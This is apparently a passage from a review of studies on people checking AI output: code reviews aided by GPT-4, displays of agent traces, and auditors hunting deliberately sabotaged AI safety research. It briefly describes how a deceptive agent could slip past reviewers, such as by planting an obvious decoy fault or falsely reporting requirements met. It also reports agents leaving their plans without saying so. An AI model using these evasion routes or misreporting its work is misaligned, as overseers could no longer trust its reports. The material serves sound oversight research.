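Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, counted how many planted issues reviewers found. They recruited 29 developers, averaging 11.4 years of programming experience, who produced 72 reviews of six small programs. Each program had a Java version and a Python version, ranging from 75 to 528 lines. The researchers planted 48 issues across the twelve versions. About 70% were faults that make code harder to maintain, such as duplicated code or documentation that doesn't match the program, and the rest were functional errors.

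Developers worked under three conditions, with 24 reviews in each. In the first, they had no aid. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4 and given a one-sentence request for a detailed code review. In the third, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers wrote this review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers that a model had generated it. As in OpenAI's experiment, developers could delete, edit or add comments.

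| | No aid | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues already in the aid (mean) | – | 42% | 100% |
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues of any kind in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Issues kept from the aid (mean) | – | 7.1 of 8.8 | 4.0 of 4.0 |
| Minutes taken, mean (median) | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Confidence out of 5 (mean) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

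Developers kept an average of 89% of the issues in each GPT-4 review. (The totals in the table give 81% because longer reviews count for more in them.) Their final reviews contained about four more issues than unaided ones, after adjustment for the program and the developer's experience. But developers given the GPT-4 review did not find more of the planted issues. Its estimated effect on the log odds of finding one was −0.004, with a standard error of 0.351.

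That estimate is almost exactly zero, but its 95% interval runs from about half the odds to about twice the odds. For an issue that an unaided developer finds half the time, the GPT-4 review might have lowered the chance to 33% or raised it to 66%. Tufano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment may have been too small.

The extra issues were mostly minor. Two developers from outside the experiment rated severity from 1 to 3, with only modest agreement. The planted issues averaged 2.2, other issues found by unaided developers 1.8, and other issues found by ChatGPT 1.6. For instance, ChatGPT suggested explanatory comments for code that was already clear, but missed that a function for converting numbers to hexadecimal used base 8 instead of base 16.

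Developers given either kind of review, even the complete one, took longer on average than developers without one, though the differences were not statistically significant. Tufano and colleagues suggest that developers needed the time to read the comments and check them against the code. Those given the complete review also could not know it was complete, so to be sure they would still have had to read the rest of the program.

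The GPT-4 review fails the earlier break-even test because it did not change sensitivity and lengthened the average review by a third. The complete review passes easily, since it doubled sensitivity and lengthened the average review by 36%. These times are noisy, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 because of measurement errors.

Reviewers' confidence did not reflect how much they had missed. Developers with the GPT-4 review typically missed half the planted issues but were about as confident as those with the complete review.

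### Where reviewers looked

The critiques also affected which parts of the program reviewers commented on. An individual review covered about as many lines with an aid as without one, but aided reviewers tended to comment on the same lines as each other. Across the 24 reviews in each condition, unaided developers commented on 484 different lines, and developers with the GPT-4 review on 371. In the Java number-conversion program, three unaided reviewers raised eight issues in places that only one of them mentioned. Three reviewers with the GPT-4 review raised three such issues.

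Two auditors who work alone may notice different things, so a company can catch more by having both review an important case. The second auditor would add less if both start from the same critique, because they are more likely to check the same lines of code.

Less informative cues can also direct attention. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eye movements of people reviewing short Python files. A comment in each file marked some passages as the work of an invented AI tool. Reviewers looked longer at the marked passages but did not examine them more thoroughly. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues in which 106 people were more likely to find a bug if it was in one of the first files they inspected. An audit tool that orders files or actions therefore influences the audit's result even if it doesn't assess them.

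Steering reviewers' attention in the right direction can be useful. In another experiment that Tufano and colleagues cite, by Spadini and colleagues, 85 people reviewed code with or without existing comments from other reviewers, and the comments helped them find certain types of bug they would otherwise have missed. Auditors need a test of highlighted lines that counts the bugs found both inside and outside the highlights. *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) draws on an experiment in which master's students looked for vulnerabilities in plain and highlighted code, but the researchers who ran that experiment had not published it.

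### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

In both experiments, reviewers found about as many problems as the critique they started from contained. CriticGPT was better than the contractors at finding bugs, so the contractors' critiques improved when they used it. The GPT-4 reviews contained 42% of the planted issues and developers alone found about 50%, so the developers had little to gain from the reviews. When the critique contained every planted issue, their final reviews usually did too. If this pattern holds more widely, an aid will raise an auditor's sensitivity only when it is clearly better than the auditor at finding harm. However, the pattern comes from comparing two quite different experiments, one of which was small.

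The experiments also measured success differently. OpenAI's raters judged the quality of a critique, and a long list of problems tends to look more comprehensive. The aided reviews in the university experiment were also longer, and they might well have been rated higher in a similar comparison even though they contained no more of the planted issues than the unaided reviews. And critiques did not clearly help OpenAI's contractors when they had to choose the correct program.

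The tasks also differed. OpenAI's code snippets were short, and each contained a clear error. The university experiment used whole programs, and most of the planted issues concerned maintainability, where reviewers can reasonably disagree about what deserves a comment.

CriticGPT's training must have helped, particularly with planted bugs, since it included bugs made in the same way. But training cannot explain the whole difference, because in OpenAI's experiment ordinary ChatGPT also found many more planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to their short reviews, and then to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. The developers in the university experiment may have been harder to improve on.

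### Help upfront or on request

One response to the steering problem is to let the reviewer decide when to consult the model. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues tried this at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025). Ten employees each reviewed two real pull requests (code changes submitted for approval). For one, an assistant running OpenAI's o4-mini model provided a summary and a list of concerns before the review began. For the other, it only answered questions. The researchers designed the on-request version partly because Tufano and colleagues had found that reviewers focus on the lines a model points out.

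Most participants preferred the review upfront, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask questions when they knew the code well or wanted to stay in control. One worried that with the upfront review, "maybe I could miss something else". Another said they would let the AI do most of the work on small, low-risk changes. That would be risky for an auditor, since the most dangerous change in the backup script was a single edited line.

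The experiment recorded what people liked and worried about, but not how many bugs they found, so it can't show whether giving help on request avoids the steering problem. However, it shows that people may choose the version more likely to steer them.

One participant suggested reading the code first and then asking the assistant whether there were further issues. Tufano and colleagues recommend the same order, because it lets reviewers form their own view before they see the model's. But an auditor who does a full review and then reads a critique spends more time per case than one working unaided, so this order is more practical when the queue is short.

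### Stronger tools in daily use

Nobody appears to have repeated the university experiment with a much stronger model and counted the planted faults that people found. Crupi and colleagues compared ChatGPT's comments with people's, and they list controlled experiments on cooperation between the two as future work. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) mentions a larger experiment with 385 developers, but that experiment varied whether the code was labelled as written by a person or an AI. Most of the newer evidence comes from tools that companies already use.

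OpenAI itself has moved on from CriticGPT, which it says was not suitable for practical deployment. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a newer reviewer that can search a whole project and run its code. Giving GPT-5 these abilities led it to catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. The new reviewer comments only when it expects the comment to be worth the developer's time:

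value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a comment has a 20% chance of being correct, takes 10 minutes to check and wastes another 5 if it is wrong. If a correct comment saves 30 minutes, its expected value is 6 − 10 − 4, or minus 8 minutes, and the reviewer should not post it. If a correct comment saves 10 hours, the expected value is plus 106 minutes. A tool tuned for everyday bugs may therefore omit comments about uncertain signs of serious harm that an auditor would want to see. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could come to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee of safety.

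According to OpenAI, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the new reviewer's comments. The rate was 46% for code written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 53% for code written by people. OpenAI takes this as a sign that the reviewer remains effective on Codex's work, even though the same underlying model writes and reviews the code. But these figures cover only problems the reviewer commented on, so they would not reflect any bugs it missed because it shared a blind spot with the writer.

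*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted 16.6% of AI suggestions and 56.5% of suggestions from people. The rate for AI suggestions is far below the 89% in the university experiment, but adopting a suggestion means changing the program, whereas keeping a comment in a review takes no effort. Experiments may therefore overstate how often people would act on an aid's points at work.

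*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports randomised trials at Meta in which a model drafted patches in response to reviewers' comments. Reviewers who saw the patches spent 5.5% longer looking at the code change because they felt responsible for checking the patch too. When Meta collapsed the patches so that reviewers saw them only if they chose to, the slowdown disappeared. A patch differs from a critique, but the trials suggest that hiding optional material can save auditors some time.

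*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers, 82% of whom had used AI for review. Those who had used it reported slightly more difficulty with the volume of reviews (correlation 0.16). AI may not have caused this, since developers with too much to review have the most reason to try it.

People checking critiques from newer models also need to do more than delete false comments. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Claude 5.5 models on reviewing patches that looked right but were wrong. At high effort, Claude Haiku approved 28 of the wrong patches, even though it had identified the defect in 16 of those reviews. It may have treated the correct behaviour as something the task did not require. A person would have had reason to question those 16 approvals only if they read the full critique as well as the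 verdict.

### Short code and ordinary faults

Neither 2024 experiment involved anything as large as an agent's work on a real project. The ChatGPT answers in OpenAI's training data averaged under 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). McAleese and colleagues also did not study bugs spread over many parts of a program. A critique that comments on one passage at a time could correctly describe both harmful edits in the backup script but miss the danger of combining them.

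Every piece of code in the main comparisons also contained a known fault, so these experiments do not show how often a critique would persuade an auditor to call a harmless action harmful. If 5% of flagged actions are harmful, an auditor spends most of the time on harmless ones. The experiments did measure a related error, how often critiques of faulty code included bugs that did not exist, but this may be more or less common in code that works.

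Most importantly, nobody had planted the faults to deceive the reviewer. OpenAI's contractors came closest, because they tried their bugs on a critic model and looked for ones it sometimes missed. But they did not write misleading explanations or arrange the rest of the code to make a bug look intentional. Reviewers look at the code a critique mentions, so an agent could hide a change by leaving an obvious fault hundreds of lines away for the critic model to report.

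## User studies of people checking the traces of AI agents

The code in the experiments above was short enough to read in full, but the traces of AI agents often are not, so researchers have tried shortening them or guiding people through them. In the one controlled comparison of a new trace display with an ordinary one, people worked slightly faster, caught no more errors, and became more confident about the errors they missed. Two other studies from 2026, one of programmers and one of people probing a chatbot, help explain these results.

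### What people miss in a full trace

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The agent was Magentic-UI, which operates a web browser, runs code and handles files. Its trace consists of a plan, a text description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once: order a Hawaiian pizza, list all the tuna appetizers on a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. They could edit the agent's plan or take over the browser. Among runs that finished in time and without technical problems, one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium answers were wrong.

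The errors were small but changed the result. In six aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the trace listed three items as added to the cart when the cart contained two, and the participant believed the trace. Much of a trace like this is the agent's own description of what it did, so it can be wrong in ways a plain software log would not be.

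Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final answer, or checked further only when something seemed unlikely. One noticed that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but trusted the answer anyway.

### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of a finished run:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. Clicking a box brought up the relevant screenshots.
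- The citation display was a short text that gave the answer, justified it and outlined the process. Underlined phrases linked to screenshots.
- The specification mostly left out the process and gave two lists. One list contained requirements, which must be true for the answer to be correct, each ticked or unticked. The other contained assumptions, which were choices that affected the answer but that the user had not specified, such as pricing a museum membership without guests.

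Each participant used all three displays and checked two wrong answers and one right answer with each. The full trace was always available beside the summary. Participants could mark an answer correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm, and the researchers accepted the last option for tasks where it was reasonable.

| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on wrong answers | 39% | 52% | 65% |
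| Accuracy on right answers | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Mean minutes per answer | 6.5 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| Times participants consulted the full trace | 4 | 2 | 8 |

Participants did best with the specification, but the evidence is limited. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23. Each display also had its own set of questions, so the errors shown in the flowchart may have been the hardest to spot.

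At face value, the specification raised sensitivity by two thirds compared with the flowchart and took about a third longer, so it would pass the break-even test. It would fail the test against the citation display, because it raised sensitivity by a quarter and took a third longer. Some of its advantage may also have come from being awkward to use. Participants found it disconnected from what the agent had done and went back to the full trace more often. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this disconnection might have made people think harder.

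### Why a sensible process persuaded people

When participants accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason they gave was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. Another found it logical that the agent had gone to an organisation's website and looked in its directory.

A reasonable process shows that the agent chose sensible steps, but not that it carried them out correctly. In the recipe task, the agent often went to the right site but did not scroll down to the appetizers. A flowchart box for "search the recipe site" would be accurate, and a reader would have no reason to object to it. Flowcharts can expose a missing step much more easily, and participants did use the process to find such errors. One saw that the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, which the question required.

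Similarly, some participants accepted wrong answers because the screenshots seemed to cover everything they would have checked, although they had not always opened them all. One participant complained that an agent's citations lead the reader to follow the agent's path and leave out other sources.

Listing assumptions helped because it revealed choices the agent had made without saying so. For example, the aquarium charges Washington residents a different price, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two of the 12 participants in the first study noticed this assumption. In the second study, participants praised the lists of assumptions, and two used them to find errors.

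Showing what the agent had failed to find was useful for a related reason. A summary of actions tends to describe what the agent found, so it doesn't show gaps in the evidence. Readers can see where to look for those gaps from an unticked requirement. One participant said that the other two displays had suggested confidence in the result "when there really wasn't any".

In the backup example, a specification might include the assumption that every account on the machine may read the archive. An auditor would be much less likely to overlook this assumption than a changed digit in a line of code. But a model that consistently overlooks file permissions would not list it. Two participants in the third study worried that details were missing when a list of assumptions was short or empty.

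Experienced developers also treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of working developers cited by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They also tend to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Both shortcuts save time, but Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that agents do depart from their plans and may not disclose this in their closing reports.

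### A faster display that caught no more errors

The third study was a controlled comparison with 12 new participants. Each participant judged four answers with Magentic-UI's ordinary trace and four with a version that added requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Two of the four answers in each set were wrong. Participants rated their confidence in each judgment from 1 to 7. They had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

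Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. This makes it possible to compare an effect on seconds with an effect on confidence ratings. For two separate groups of observations, the usual formula is:

g = (1 − 3 / (4N − 9)) × (mean with the aid − mean without it) / pooled standard deviation

N is the total number of observations, and the first factor corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. For example, participants took an average of 271 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the ordinary trace and 230 with the new display. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the difference is −0.67 standard deviations, or −0.65 after the correction. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

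| | Ordinary trace | New display | Hedges' g (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all answers | 73% | 77% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Seconds taken, all answers | 233 | 221 | −0.29 (−1.95 to 1.26) |
| Seconds taken, errors caught | 271 | 230 | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence, errors missed | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

Only the interval for confidence excludes zero, and it barely does. That interval is probably too narrow, because its calculation treats judgements as independent when several came from the same person.

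The small rise in accuracy came from rejecting fewer right answers, not from catching more errors. Participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, but they rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the new display (counts inferred from the paper's averages). Sensitivity was therefore 54% with both displays, while the false-positive rate fell from 8% to zero. In Chen and colleagues' study, longer accounts made model overseers reject more good recommendations, so people and models may react to added detail in opposite ways.

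The researchers suspect that the green ticks made people more confident about errors they had missed. The researchers had written the annotations by hand, following the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a tick. Readers then saw the agent's mistake repeated in a form that looked like the result of a check. A trusted model that tested each requirement itself should produce fewer false ticks, but it would still produce them for the kinds of error it can't detect.

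Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. One said they could verify particular facts but not whether the agent's search had been complete. Something else could still be wrong however many checks pass, which is the asymmetry in Fok and Weld's maze example.

Higher confidence matters because auditors who are in doubt have a reason to spend longer on a case or ask a colleague. The study did not test whether confident participants would have made worse decisions later. It may have understated the display's effect on accuracy because, with either version, many participants redid the task themselves using the web. Several said they would not do this in everyday use.

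### Hidden defects in a coding agent's work

Dissanayake and colleagues studied how people check an agent's work without a separate aid. Their 36 participants, most of them intermediate Python programmers, used a coding agent to write six short functions of the kind gym booking software might need. The agent's code was correct for two functions, failed the automatic checks for two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect for the other two. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

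The hidden defects were simple once someone thought to test for them. A billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, so a charge followed by an equal refund still left a balance. A timetable function used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so it merged back-to-back classes into one.

Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. The rate ranged from 1 in 12 on the timetable task to 9 in 12 on the billing task, but average confidence stayed between 3.8 and 4.5 out of 5 on every task. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 for 34 of the 43 defects they missed. An audit team that rechecked only the cases its auditors felt unsure about would therefore have missed most of these defects.

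Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they checked, based on their ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is their observable checking, such as reading the code, running tests or questioning the agent. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants showed behavioural oversight, meaning they did some checking beyond what the task required. But often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases, they examined a specific risk related to the requirements, and in 35 of those they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They misread this evidence in five cases and recognised the defect in the other 30, fixing it in 26. They fixed the defect by other routes in two more cases.

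The biggest loss came when participants had to decide what to test, so an aid could probably help most at that step. A prompt as specific as "try a charge and an equal refund" might have helped more than general encouragement to be careful. A company also should not judge its auditors by activity alone, because most people who missed a defect would still have had a record of opening the file and running a test, which is evidence of behavioural oversight.

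The time participants spent on a task was a better indicator of whether they had resolved its hidden defect than their confidence was. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes where they did not, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were also somewhat informative. The sixteen who caught one hidden defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, almost one point more thorough on the task where they caught it.

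Programming skill seemed to help people resolve hidden defects, while experience with agents did not. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although only six participants were beginners and seven were advanced. If the pattern holds, companies cannot replace knowledge of the code with practice at supervising agents.

### Auditors with and without AI help

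Dissanayake and colleagues had no comparison group with a separate aid. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* compares the same people with and without help, but their job was to provoke failures rather than read traces. The 71 auditors were students at a US university, and most had never tested an AI system this way. They tried to make a shopping chatbot misbehave, for example by asking which supplements could replace a diabetic parent's medication.

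Each student worked for 12 minutes alone and 12 minutes with three aids, and about half of them started with the aids. One aid suggested prompts to try, another identified the type and severity of any failure in the finished conversation, and the third drafted the report, but the students made the final decisions.

With the aids, students tried an average of 3.3 attack strategies and 3.1 product categories, up from 2.5 of each. The average number of failure types they covered rose only from 2.4 to 2.6, which was not statistically significant. As a group, the unaided students had already covered every strategy and failure type, so the aids broadened what each student covered without adding any category the group had missed. That broader individual coverage would be more valuable to a company with two auditors than to one with seventy.

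Suggestions could also narrow the search. Six students described being anchored by them, and one began writing prompts in the model's style. But prompts that students wrote themselves succeeded more often in the aided session (12.9%) than in the unaided one (4.4%). The students may have learned from the examples, though the study was not designed to test this.

Because the time was fixed, any gain in speed would show up as more prompts sent. The students sent 310 prompts with the aids and 248 without, an increase of 25%. However, 32 of the 71 students sent the same number in both sessions, and six sent fewer with the aids.

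The effect on judgement is harder to interpret. The failure detector flagged 275 of the 310 aided exchanges, and the students recorded the same type of failure as the detector in 96% of those and the same severity in 81%. They rated 43% of aided exchanges as high or critical, compared with 14% of unaided ones. They submitted 150 of the 160 drafted reports unchanged. But they counted only 51 of the 310 aided prompts as successful attacks, so they apparently did not treat every flag as a real failure.

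Nobody independently checked which attacks had succeeded. The success rate more than tripled with the aids, which could reflect better attacks, a greater readiness to call something a failure, or both. The aids and the chatbot both ran on Gemini 2.5 models, so they may share blind spots.

People who can see a model's label before choosing their own may agree with it too easily. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), a reviewer checked automatic labels on 90 agent traces with the labels in view, and confirmed every label in one step on 67 of them. As the paper points out, this procedure favours agreement. Agreement can also look high because most cases are alike. One label recorded whether the agent had verified its work, and the human answer was "no" in 75 of 81 cases. Agreement on that label, adjusted for chance in much the same way as CAPA, was only 0.29 on a scale where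 1 is perfect.

### Speed, accuracy and confidence compared

| | Speed | Accuracy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | 5% less time per answer with the new display | 54% of wrong answers caught with either display | Higher with the new display when people missed an error |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | No aided comparison | 39% of hidden defects resolved | Nearly the same whether people caught or missed the defect |
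| *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* | 25% more prompts in the same time | More reported failures, without an independent check | No ratings reported |

People worked faster with the aids in both studies that tested them, but neither study showed that people became better at telling good work from bad. Where researchers measured participants' confidence, it was a poor predictor of whether a participant had missed an error.

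*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for reviewing debt cases in which a court may rule against a defendant who has not responded. Reviewers with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and took 24% to 34% less time, depending on the legal requirement, and their confidence did not rise significantly. The assistant probably helped in part because reviewers had a fixed list of requirements to compare with documents in the file, whereas an auditor of an agent's work has no complete list of what could be wrong.

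### Why a monitor's queue would be harder

Wrong answers were far more common in these experiments than harmful actions are likely to be in a monitor's queue. They made up half the answers in the third Microsoft study and two thirds in the second, and a third of the programming tasks had a hidden defect. This affects the apparent time savings. In the third Microsoft study, the new display cut the average time on wrong answers from 262 to 232 seconds, but the time on right answers rose from 204 to 211. If only 5% of answers were wrong, the average check would take about 212 seconds with the new display and 207 without it. These differences are small enough to be chance, but there is no sign in the study that the display saves time on harmless cases, which would take up most of an auditor's week. Fewer false alarms could be a more valuable benefit, if the two rejected answers reflect a real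 effect.

A low base rate of harmful actions may also weaken auditors' attention. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure. When one correct task came in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from six people, and the researchers call it suggestive. If one correct result is enough to relax someone's scrutiny, an auditor who reads twenty harmless cases between harmful ones may struggle to stay attentive. Mitchell and colleagues describe a related problem, approval fatigue, in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them. The Microsoft sessions lasted only an hour, so they could not show what happens over weeks of auditing.

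The participants were technology workers, programmers and students, and none of the studies tested trained auditors on a real queue. In the second and third Microsoft studies, the researchers made the displays by hand. Software that generated the displays could make further mistakes, such as leaving out an assumption or linking a requirement to the wrong screenshot.

Finally, the errors were ordinary mistakes or defects planted in code, and no agent was trying to deceive the person checking its work. Participants trusted orderly plans, plausible steps and visible evidence, all of which a deceptive agent could supply. If the display based its ticks on the agent's own account, as in the third Microsoft study, a deceptive agent could get a green tick by falsely reporting that it had met the requirement.

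## AI-assisted audits of deliberately corrupted research

In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had 25 people audit research with help from AI models. In about half the cases, the research's author was trying to mislead them. The auditors could barely tell corrupted research from honest research, and they missed most of the flaws.

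### The auditors' task

The research consisted of ten small AI safety projects, carried out by a human expert standing in for a future AI agent. One project tested whether a model behaves differently when told to adopt another model's identity. The projects produced 22 research records, 10 of them honest and 12 deliberately corrupted so that the final report reached a misleading conclusion. The corrupted records contained 33 flaws. The paper classes 17 of these as major, meaning that leaving any one of them uncorrected would badly distort the conclusion.

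Auditors worked on one record at a time. They received the research question, the final report, the code and results, a log of commands and file changes, and software for browsing all of it. They knew that each record had a 50% chance of being corrupted. They had 90 minutes per audit, not counting time spent writing reports or waiting for programs to run. After 30, 60 and 90 minutes, they estimated the probability that the record was corrupted and made exactly five guesses about specific flaws, each with a proposed fix. Each auditor completed between one and ten audits. Of the 104 audits in total, 55 were of corrupted records and 49 were of honest ones.

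Every record came with two audits written by Claude Opus 4.8. For one, several copies of the model searched the record from different angles, and another copy discarded any problem too small to change the main conclusion. For the other, seven copies each nominated the one thing they would most want to rerun, and further copies investigated the two or three strongest nominations in depth. Auditors could also use any other AI model released by June 1, 2026, and run new experiments with no limit on computing. (The first 11 audits came with only one supplied audit and fewer tools, but leaving them out hardly changes the results.)

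Each supplied audit gave a verdict and cited evidence in particular files, which the auditor could look up. But the instructions required Opus to propose five fixes even if it thought the record was honest. The auditor of an honest record therefore started with up to ten suggested problems, none of which was sabotage.

### Ratings close to chance

After 90 minutes, auditors gave a median probability of corruption of 54% for corrupted records and 40% for honest ones. The AUROC was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.37 to 0.77. That interval includes 0.5, the score for guessing, so auditors may have had no ability to tell the records apart, or a moderately useful one.

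The Brier score measures how accurate the probabilities themselves were. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, which counts as 1 for a corrupted record and 0 for an honest one:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − truth)²

An auditor who gives an 80% chance that a record is corrupted scores 0.04 if it is corrupted (an error of 0.2, squared) and 0.64 if it is honest (an error of 0.8, squared). Lower scores are better, and squaring penalises confident mistakes heavily. An auditor who always says 50% scores 0.250 on every record.

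The auditors scored 0.264. They would have done slightly better by answering 50% every time without opening the files.

This is compatible with an AUROC above 0.5, because AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings. Suppose that records with certain warning signs have a 60% chance of being corrupted. An auditor who always rates them at 60% will have an average Brier score of 0.24 on those records, and one who always says 90% will average 0.33, even though both rank them above the rest. The ratings in the study contained a little information, but were more extreme than that information justified.

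| | 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 90 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Brier score | 0.283 | 0.267 | 0.264 |
| Score on major flaws | 20.9% | 18.4% | 25.2% |
| Score on minor flaws | 14.3% | 21.6% | 18.4% |

Longer audits may have helped a little. The 95% interval for the change in AUROC from 30 to 90 minutes is −0.13 to 0.24.

Auditors were not noticeably more suspicious of the worst cases either. Shenoy and colleagues had models rate how far each corrupted report departed from the honest one on the same question, and their ratings were almost unrelated to how suspicious the auditors were (correlation 0.10). Surprising results were also not a reliable warning sign, because honest results were hard to predict. Researchers who tried to predict them for six of the projects were fully right only 40% of the time.

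### What a flag would mean at a low base rate

About half the records in the study were corrupted, but a company would hope that far fewer of its own were. Suppose an auditor flags a record whenever they think it is more likely than not to be corrupted. In the study, this rule flagged 30 of the 55 audits of corrupted records (a sensitivity of 54.5%) and 17 of the 49 audits of honest ones (a false-positive rate of 34.7%). If p is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

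p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

If auditors reviewed 10,000 records and 1% were corrupted, they would flag about 55 of the 100 corrupted records and 3,435 of the 9,900 honest ones. About 1.6% of the flags, or one in 64, would be correct. If the auditors flagged records at random, 1% of the flags would be correct.

A stricter threshold does not solve the problem:

| Flag if the auditor's probability is at least | Corrupted records flagged | Honest records flagged | Correct flags at a 1% base rate | Correct flags at a 5% base rate |
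|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 82% | 73% | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 55% | 35% | 1.6% | 7.6% |
| 70% | 22% | 20% | 1.1% | 5.3% |

At a threshold of 90%, auditors flagged two corrupted records and no honest ones. Because only 49 audits were of honest records, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 6%. This threshold would also miss more than 96% of the corrupted records.

At 90 minutes each, 10,000 audits would take 15,000 hours. For each corrupted record it correctly flagged, the company would need about 275 auditor hours and would then have to investigate 63 false alarms. For half the flags to be correct, about 39% of the reviewed records would have to be corrupted. A monitor that selected records for audit would raise the share of corrupted records, but it would have to be very good to raise it to 39%.

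These figures are based on the assumption that auditors would behave the same way at any base rate. Auditors who knew that only 1% of records were corrupted would presumably flag fewer records, which amounts to using a stricter threshold.

### Finding the flaws

Even if a company cannot tell whether research was corrupted, it could benefit from auditors finding flaws, because it could correct them whatever their cause. Shenoy and colleagues gave full credit for a guess precise enough that fixing what it described would remove the flaw, and half credit for a vaguer one. Several auditors reviewed each record, and most records had several flaws, so there were 155 chances to identify a flaw. Auditors fully identified the flaw in 27 cases (17%), partially identified it in 14 (9%) and missed it in 114 (74%).

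In 32 of the 55 audits of corrupted records, the auditor did not identify any major flaw, even partially. In eight, the auditor fully identified every major flaw. Sixteen of the 33 flaws were not identified at all by any auditor.

Of the 22 full identifications of a flaw that auditors had made after 30 minutes, only 13 were still graded as full at 90 minutes. Auditors may have convinced themselves that correct answers were wrong, or the grading may have varied between reports.

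Auditors were also poor at telling which of their guesses were right. Their median confidence was 30% in guesses that matched a planted flaw and 20% in those that did not. On corrupted records, about a quarter of their guesses matched. The auditors' scores overstate how useful their reports would be to a company, because a correct guess earned full credit even if the auditor thought it unlikely and listed it with four wrong ones.

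In one record, an auditor fully identified the only major flaw but still thought the research was more likely to be honest. That can be reasonable, because honest researchers also choose poor methods and make mistakes. With the backup script, an auditor who noticed that every account could read the archive would know at once that something was wrong. But in research, an auditor may have to run a new experiment to learn whether a questionable choice changed the result, and even then would not know whether the researcher made it on purpose.

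The auditors' experience with machine learning and AI safety had no clear relationship with how many major flaws they found, and neither did the number of audits they had already done. Only 15 people answered the questions about experience, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

### Aided people and models alone

Shenoy and colleagues also had nine models audit the records on their own, using the same two procedures that produced the supplied Opus audits. The table gives results for people and four of those models. "Pooled" means the researchers took the better of two audits for each flaw.

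| | Major flaws, one audit | Major flaws, two audits pooled | Minor flaws, one audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 25.2% | 37.9% | 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (the supplied audits) | 27.9% | 38.2% | 20.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.2% | 47.1% | 26.6% |
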